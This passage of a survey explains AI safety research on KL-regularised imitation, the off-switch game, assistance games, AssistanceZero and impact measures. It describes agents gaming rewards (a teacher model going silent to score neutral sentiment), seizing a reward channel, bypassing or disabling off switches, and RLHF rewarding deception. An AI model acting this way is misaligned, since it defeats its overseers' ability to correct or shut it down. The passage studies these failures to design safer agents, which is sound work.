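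Their main theorem concerns new situations. The imitator in the theorem weighs all computable hypotheses about the people, as AIXI does for its environment. Under one kind of hypothesis, which also appears in the Golden Handcuffs proof, the people act as usual until a simple event that has never happened, such as the date reaching 2040, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. No data so far count against this hypothesis. It is longer than the ordinary one only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward function, a search for a high-scoring policy, and a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy should come. If these add up to 100 bits, the imitator must give the switch in behaviour a probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>.

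An agent can exploit that share by waiting for the event and then maximising reward. Its total KL divergence is about 100 bits, no matter how long it continues or how well the people behaved. This matters if near-maximal reward requires something terrible, such as seizing the reward channel, and the agent is clever enough to do it.

A tight limit on the agent's whole lifetime would block the switch, which takes about a hundred bits. Quantilizing the entire lifetime once with *q* = 0.01, for example, uses less than 7 bits. But an agent that quantilizes each action with *q* = 0.5 can use one bit per action, so 100 actions may be enough for the switch. An RLHF allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens.

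More data barely helps, because the imitator can rule out a switch only after the event has happened, and the agent then needs only a slightly more complicated event. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They do not blame KL divergence in particular, and show that a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, does worse even with a perfect imitation, because it makes only reward-maximising actions more likely.

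### A teacher who says nothing

No one can run the imitator in the theorem, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

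Mixtral was also the base policy. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a good strategy or learned nothing. So the team built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They kept three agents at each budget, after discarding one that had learned too little.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the classifier scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of this budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could only partly enforce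 the silence. When conversations were longer but the total budget was unchanged, the share of empty lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20.

GPT-3.5-turbo rated unmodified Mixtral's transcripts above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. A 10-nat budget corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

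The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely show, with only a small KL penalty. It does not test whether near-maximal reward requires simple policies. Silence is simple for another reason, and it was a bad result but not a dangerous one. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the full failure.

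### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed solution is to use as the base policy an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda published in 2022. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives 60%, 39% and 1%. The imitator assigns 60%, 30% and 0%. With the remaining 10% probability, it asks a person what to do.

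The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. If one of the hypotheses is the true demonstrator and *α* is small enough, that hypothesis stays in the set forever with high probability. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. So an agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator, and it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

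The drawback is that the agent sometimes refuses to act. If the hypotheses disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero and no policy fits the budget. The 2022 paper proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of asking can exceed 10% only a finite number of times. A smaller *α* makes the imitator safer, but also makes it consider more hypotheses, which produces more disagreement. Staying close to human behaviour may also limit how far the agent can surpass people.

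Nobody has tested this combination. In its general form, the imitator is as incomputable as AIXI, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "we currently lack the tools to evaluate this proposal empirically". An obvious approximation is to train several language models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. Cohen and colleagues consider this a possible first step but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, because models trained on similar data may all omit the same hypothesis.

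## Assistance games: agents that are uncertain what their user wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who share one reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the person knows, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person does. The assistant asks, watches or accepts correction when it expects to earn more reward that way, whereas the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed asks for help because its definition contains a rule for asking. Researchers tried assistance games on small problems for about a decade, and in 2025 a team at Berkeley trained an assistant that helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

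### A reward that only one player knows

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, wanted a common framework for software such as email sorters and desktop assistants. In their model, the user picks a goal from a list, the assistant sees everything except the goal, and the two take turns. They treated the user as part of the assistant's environment, with fixed habits that depend on the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the user a second player, who can change behaviour to teach the assistant.

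An assistance game extends a Markov decision process to two players, a human and a robot, and adds a set of possible goals. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ) depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and the goal θ. The goal is drawn at random at the start, with probabilities that both players know, but only the human sees the result. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

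Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning alone. A robot that watched people get their morning coffee and adopted the reward it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching and do the task efficiently, which is often a poor way to teach a robot what they want.

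In one example, the user first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the user and a staple 0.51. Making two staples earns 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each, but a robot that expects the user to act efficiently then concludes that the user probably prefers staples by a wide margin. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the user makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The user therefore gives up 0.02 points at first and gains 4.1 later. In the best pair of policies, the user makes one of each whenever a paperclip's value lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The game's definition doesn't require the user to teach or the robot to learn, but they do so because they share the reward.

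### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers, applies this reasoning to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but does not know *U*, the action's value to the user. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the user to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

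Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, so switching off, which is worth 0, is better. But a rational user who knows *U* would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for the user is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A more confident robot should also wait. If it gives +10 a probability of 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5.

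Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational user, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is a case of the decision theory principle that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The result requires the user's choice to carry information about *U*. If the switch went off at random, waiting would yield a fraction of the action's expected value, which can't exceed the value of the better of acting and switching off.

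### A user who makes mistakes

Real users sometimes press the wrong button. In the paper's model of error, the user allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>)

The user is almost perfectly rational when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. Mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With β = 5, the user wrongly stops the +10 action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the −20 action about 2% of the time.

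| Robot's choice | Value if 60% sure the action is good | Value if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational user | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a user with β = 5 | 5.14 | 8.35 |

The unsure robot still waits, but the confident robot acts at once because it expects to lose more from mistaken vetoes than it would gain from correct ones. This can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

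If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here E[π′] measures how much the user's chance of allowing the action rises as *U* rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the user overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive when the robot is more uncertain about *U* or the user is more discerning, and less attractive when the robot strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

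The formula depends only on the robot's beliefs, not on the action's real value. If a programming mistake leaves the robot certain that a harmful action is worth +10, and it thinks the user errs even occasionally, it will bypass the off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a matching result for a game in which the user first communicates a preference. When the user is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on machine learning models that fail to account for uncertainty.

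Making every robot very uncertain is not a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much value a robot produces for a population of customers when it has only a noisy reading of what each one wants. The robot produced the most value when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

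### A wrong guess that nobody can correct

A robot can become impossible to correct even while it is uncertain what its user wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, one of which is an L. Two blocks are already stacked. A block placed at the side fits both shapes, while a block placed on top fits only the L.

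The robot assumes the person acts as if building alone, so it expects a side block every time if the goal is the other shape, and half the time if the goal is the L. Suppose the robot starts 70% sure of the L, but the person wants the other shape and places a block at the side. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the other shape rises from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46%. The robot still favours the L and completes it by adding a block on top. If the person had placed a block on top, the robot would have completed the L by adding one at the side. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the L, no move by the person can prevent the robot from completing it, however rational the robot takes the person to be.

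Lazarski and Fisac remove the problem by having the robot assume that the person is trying to teach it. Only the L needs a block on top, so a person who wanted the L would have placed one there. If the person places a block on the side instead, the robot infers that they want the other shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the game if and only if a different first action can signal each goal, in which case the robot's starting belief no longer matters. Other researchers have questioned whether robots should interpret people this way, since the person may not be trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate.

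### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, raised a more basic objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. The robot waits because it can learn something about *U* from the user's decision. Once it has learned everything it can about what the user wants, the incentive to wait disappears.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the user's decision is the only source of information about *U*. They concede in their conclusion that, with another source, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the numerical example, suppose the robot could find out *U* with certainty by reading the user's messages. It would earn 6 by disabling the switch, reading them and acting only if *U* was positive, compared with 5.14 by waiting for the user with β = 5.

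Uncertainty about the user's goal gives a robot good reason to defer while it is learning, but it cannot guarantee that a mistaken robot will accept shutdown, which other designs try to secure more directly. The usual reply is that a robot that has correctly learned what the user wants does not need correcting, so it can safely stop deferring. This assumes realizability, meaning that the robot's hypotheses include the user's true goal. If the designers left that goal out, more evidence will make the robot confident in whichever wrong goal fits best, and it will stop deferring while it still needs correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that even a robot that knows the user's utility function exactly should keep listening if the user knows some fact about the world that it lacks. This reason to defer no longer applies once the robot knows more about the world than the user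 does.

### Planning with a hidden goal

Building an assistant requires solving the game, at least approximately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game can be rewritten as a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the goal. The assistant can choose the best action from the current state and its beliefs about the goal, without remembering the whole history. In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues added that if the user's way of behaving is fixed, the assistant's side of the game is itself a POMDP, so developers can use standard methods to train an assistant against a model of the user.

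Solving a POMDP exactly is usually impractical. Fern and colleagues proved that even their simpler version is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the problems that most computer scientists believe are harder than those in NP. In the 2016 rewriting, the planner also has to consider every rule that the user might follow. A rule lists one action for each possible goal, so three actions and six goals give 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 rules, and every further goal triples the number.

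Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the planner can skip nearly all of the user's possible responses. Because the user knows the goal, the planner can directly calculate the user's best response to any plan the robot might follow. They tested this on a game in which a person and a robot cook a dish together, but only the person knows which dish. With two ingredients and three recipes, the older exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

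### Small tests before 2025

Fern and colleagues tested approximate planners on 12 computer science students. In one game, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch an item, opening a door at every step, and the assistant tried to open the right door before the student did. The assistant saved 51% to 55% of the student's actions, depending on the planning method. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one given the goal would have saved 78%. In a kitchen game with eight recipes, the assistant saved 54% to 64%.

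They also tested the assistant with a simulated user on records of 810 real requests to open or save a file, spread over 226 folders. The new assistant needed an average of 1.23 clicks per request, compared with 1.37 for an existing hand-built program that suggested folders. Part of the improvement came from making new suggestions when the user ignored the first ones, which the older program did not do. Of these early tests, this one came closest to ordinary office software.

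In the exact solution to the cooking game, the user's actions teach the robot which dish to make. A user who wants tomato soup adds tomatoes at once. A user who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, which would be wasteful if the user were cooking alone but lets the robot infer that the dish is not soup. In tests with three ingredients, pairs that followed this solution always made the right dish, whereas pairs based on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time. When Malik and colleagues simulated users who did not teach, the success rate was about 70% if the users were otherwise rational and about 40% if they were not otherwise rational. A small pilot with real people gave some encouraging evidence that people do teach robots, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

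Uncertainty can also make an assistant more careful. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in a small puzzle world of doors, keys and gems. One chose the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it considered possible. The other pursued a single goal, picked at random in proportion to its probability. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, the first assistant kept both reachable. The second was less safe. In the one problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, the first assistant failed, while the second sometimes helped by luck.

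### Why the method stayed small

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why so few people had studied assistance games as a way to train AI assistants. First, the assistant must plan while uncertain about its reward, which researchers considered computationally intractable. Second, training with assistance games, unlike RLHF, requires a model of how people will respond to the assistant, and a poor model can produce an assistant that works badly with real people.

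They then created a much larger test, in which a user and an assistant build a house together in a simplified Minecraft. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types, counting air. Only the user can see the blueprint. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. An action earns 1 point if it brings the building a step closer to the blueprint and loses 1 if it takes the building a step further away. There are over 10<sup>400</sup> possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 goals. Houses have a good deal of structure, so an assistant can dig out a foundation knowing only its outline, but it can't guess the final decorations.

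### Why PPO failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with the PPO algorithm, so it had to learn from its score alone. It trained with a simulated user, and they tested it on houses it had not seen. The simulated user working alone completed 70.8% of each house with 200 block actions. With the PPO assistant, the pair completed 71.6% with 203 actions, and the assistant's own share was zero.

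Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on what the user did and because even a sensible guess about a hidden house often turned out wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing or breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. After several adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, it built 7.2% of the house. They warn that a reward based only on the assistant's own actions no longer defines an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the user from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

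### Four predictions and a tree search

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network that estimates which moves look promising and how well the game will go from each position. The rules of chess or Go provide everything else the search needs. In an assistance game, what happens next also depends on the user, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero's network therefore has two more outputs. One gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, and the other predicts the user's next action.

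Before each move, the search tries an assistant action, samples a likely user response, scores the result using the predicted blueprint and continues from there. If the network predicts a 70% probability that a spot should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it would be worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to leave the spot alone until it has seen more. Over many simulated games, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict blueprints and user actions more accurately.

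With the same simulated user, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the pair completed 79.8% with 158 user actions. Turning off the search after training did not change the results, so the trained network had learned most of what the search contributed. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero, as expected if it has to infer the goal from a sequence of actions.

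### Finding a realistic user

These results came from one simulated user, but the assistant also had to work with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as assistant. They compared eight models of the user with these recordings.

Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built too fast, finishing 99% to 100% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them finished only 41% in ten minutes. A method called piKL combines the two by running a tree search that stays close to an imitation model. The version trained on all 18 sessions finished 75% in ten minutes and predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation. The team chose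 this version for the main comparison, also because assistants trained with piKL models worked best with the other simulated users.

### Results against other training methods

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that mimic two stages of language-model training. To mimic pretraining, they had a simulated user build 10,000 houses and trained a network to predict the user's actions without showing it the blueprint. Like a code-completion tool, the resulting assistant acts when it can confidently predict what the user will do next. To mimic supervised fine-tuning, they trained that network further to copy the experienced human assistant, trying 540 combinations of training settings. The table shows the results with the piKL user.

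| Assistant | House completed | User's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The supervised assistant was trained on only nine recorded sessions with a human assistant, so a company with thousands of sessions might train a much better one. But AssistanceZero also had very little human data, and it made better use of that data by practising with a simulated user on blueprints for which the program had the correct solution.

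The team then tested the assistants on 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the supervised assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the supervised assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break other wrong blocks itself.

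AssistanceZero approximates an assistance game. Its beliefs come from a trained network rather than exact Bayesian updating, and it is trained to suit a simulated user. The study is good evidence that the approach can produce a useful assistant for far more goals than before. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the game has no off switch and a wrong block is easy to remove.

### A limit on efficient learning

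*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well any fast algorithm can do. In its version of the game, the user and the assistant play many rounds. In each round, the user has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. A joint policy specifies the user's action for each preference and the assistant's response to each action. With only ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5<sup>15</sup> (about 30 billion) joint policies.

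The assistant's half of the joint policy works like a menu. It assigns one response to each user action, and the user picks the action whose response best suits their current preference. An improvement to the menu helps less when the menu is already good. This property, called submodularity, allows fast algorithms to find good menus without checking them all. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms with which the two players earn, on average over many rounds, at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned.

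They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few computer scientists believe. The limit applies to the hardest games, so it does not imply that an assistant for houses or office work must lose 37% of the available reward. In practice, a further weakness is that the paper's algorithm achieves its guarantee only if the user follows it too.

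### How RLHF compares

RLHF and assistance games both assume that designers cannot write down what people want, and both infer it from what people do. But the people who judge answers in RLHF don't take part in the task, whereas the user in an assistance game does.

RLHF also usually fixes an estimate of what people want, the reward model, before the assistant starts work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward loses nothing by treating its average estimate as the truth. An agent that could have asked the user does lose something. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a correct answer scores 1 point, and making the user answer a question subtracts 0.1. Guessing the likelier meaning scores 0.6 on average, while asking first scores 0.9. But if training scores each message separately, the question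 gets no credit for the better answer that follows. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions for this reason.

They also argue that RLHF can reward deception, because a model scores well if it fools the person judging it. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's real goal, so the model gets no reward for fooling the user.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a full RLHF baseline, so their experiments do not directly test these claims against RLHF. They explain that RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent and compares single responses. In the building game, more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a judge would struggle to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. They add that supervised fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

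In a proposed assistance game for language models, the messages are the actions and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations. Another would read the description and judge whether the assistant completed the task by the end of the conversation. In a programming version, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user had missed.

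This plan would bring back a proxy reward. In the building game, a program compares every block with the blueprint, so persuasion can't raise the score. A language model that judges conversations can make mistakes, and training would favour an assistant that exploited them. The simulated user could also have exploitable habits. Hidden tests are less vulnerable to persuasion, but they only check what the test writers thought of.

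Developers can also change RLHF one piece at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lior Shani and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human preferences over several turns of conversation. This training can credit a clarifying question for the answer it leads to, but the reward still comes from people's judgement of the conversation, not from the goal itself.

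## Impact measures: penalising side effects nobody listed

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly will break a vase that stands on the shortest path. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to do the same for scratched furniture, injured people and every other kind of damage. An impact measure is a single penalty for changing the world, meant to cover damage that nobody listed. It does not require the robot to learn what its user wants, as an assistance game does. It also differs from a quantilizer, which would still sometimes choose the path through the vase.

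### Reward minus change

Most impact measures have the same form. At each step the agent receives

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state it is compared with, and *d* measures how far apart the two are. The designer chooses the weight *β*. If walking round the vase loses the robot 2 points and the penalty for breaking something is 5, the robot walks round. If its task is to make an omelette worth 50 points, it still breaks three eggs, because it ends up with 50 − 15 = 35 points instead of none. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the vase and the omelette to explain why they prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions, which would forbid the omelette however much the user wanted it.

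Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already proposed this form for very powerful AI. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on, which they make possible by sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. One version of their penalty describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI loses points if turning it on shifts the probabilities of their values. They hope that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities. The proposal is theoretical, and later researchers replaced both the baseline and the list of quantities with something a program could compute.

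### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the state of the room when the robot started, but this penalises the robot for changes it didn't cause. If someone in the room eats lunch, the room can never return to its starting state, so the robot has a reason to take the food away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

The robot can instead compare the room with how it would look now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The lunch disappears in both cases, so the robot isn't penalised. But suppose its task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be in pieces, so after the rescue it loses points at every step because the vase is intact. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back on. This behaviour, called offsetting, undoes the benefit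 of the task.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the penalty stops. This baseline can miss delayed damage. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. The usual fix is to simulate the future after the action and after inaction, then compare the results.

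*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this repair also has a gap, using another vase example. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock the vase over. The simulation predicts this, so the robot is penalised for opening the door. It gets the same penalty whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no incentive to close it. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the vase in the comparison is intact, and the robot can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

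Krakovna and colleagues recommended the one-step baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended the baseline of inaction since the start. They point out that closing the door is also offsetting, but of a desirable kind. To prevent the undesirable kind, they suggest rewarding the robot for every state in which the vase is safe, instead of once for picking it up. The task reward then has to describe success fully, but it still does not have to list side effects.

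### Three measures of change

A simple way to measure change is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. This fails as soon as a task requires anything irreversible. A robot that has broken one egg can't restore the kitchen, so its penalty is already at the maximum, and setting the kitchen on fire adds nothing to it.

*Relative reachability*, the 2018 measure, counts all the states that the agent has made harder to reach:

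*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum covers every state *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in *x*, falls towards 0 as the journey from *s* gets longer, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. A room with 10 squares and two vases has 40 states, because the agent can be on any square and each vase can be intact or broken. If we ignore distance, breaking one vase puts 20 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts 30 out of reach, for 0.75. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so in a room with ten vases, breaking the last adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

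*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which it does not pursue, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)

*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent could expect under extra function *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued *i* as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose one extra function rewards arranging flowers in the vase, with an attainable value of 10, and another rewards mopping the floor, with a value of 30. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the fraction is 10/40. The robot loses about 0.17 points if *λ*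 is 0.67, the default in the experiments.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that.

The *future-tasks* approach adds a bonus for leaving the world fit for whatever the user wants next. In a world without chance, the bonus is

*β* *D* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(*i*) *γ*<sup>max(*n*<sub>*i*</sub>, *n*′<sub>*i*</sub>)</sup>

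*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is to reach state *i*, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of steps needed to reach it from the current state, and *n*′<sub>*i*</sub> is the number needed from the baseline state. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − *γ* before then, where *γ* is slightly below 1. With *γ* = 0.99, a next task ten steps away contributes 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.9, before weighting, while a task that needs an intact vase contributes nothing once the vase is broken. If the lunch would have disappeared anyway, *n*′<sub>*i*</sub> is infinite for any task involving the lunch, so the robot gains nothing by saving it.

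The theorems behind these measures are modest and don't limit how much damage the agent does. Turner and colleagues prove that a standard learning algorithm converges to a stable solution for AUP. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the future-tasks bonus gives the agent no incentive to interfere in a deterministic environment.

### Tests on small grids

The first tests used gridworlds, including the one in which a robot can push a box into a corner. Leike and colleagues had trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in that gridworld for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward without regard to whether they could still move the box. Neither had an impact penalty, so the results showed only that the problem was real.

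In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues combined several measures with each baseline, training every combination 20 times for 10,000 episodes. With relative reachability (the version in which distance counts), the perverse behaviour appeared where they expected it:

| Baseline | Sushi that a customer is about to eat | Vase on a conveyor belt | Box near a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Rescues the vase | Keeps the box movable |
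| Inaction since the start | Leaves the sushi | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Keeps the box movable |
| Inaction for one step | Leaves the sushi | Rescues the vase | Keeps the box movable |

The simpler measure, based on returning to the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because for each grid the team chose the *β* that scored best on the hidden performance function. A designer who had such a function would not need an impact measure. In its 2020 experiments, the team instead used the largest *β* that still let the agent finish its task, a choice that requires no hidden information.

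Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids, using 30 extra reward functions that each assigned a random number to every state. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet that was moving toward a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
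| Ordinary Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction since the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with a perfect model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The off switch is another case of delayed effects. The agent had two steps to disable it, so doing nothing in the first step still left time to act in the second. In an example with one extra function that rewards staying on, disabling the switch at once appears to change the attainable value by only 1 compared with doing nothing for one step, but the change is about 250 compared with being shut down. The agent with a perfect model simulated nine steps ahead, so it measured the full difference.

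Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests mainly because it used a different baseline from AUP's and penalised only losses, not because it counts states. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five grids with AUP's choices. They were more surprised that random reward functions worked at all, and that five were enough on the crate grid. They explain this by arguing that an action that closes off options tends to reduce the attainable value of most goals, including the one the designers failed to specify.

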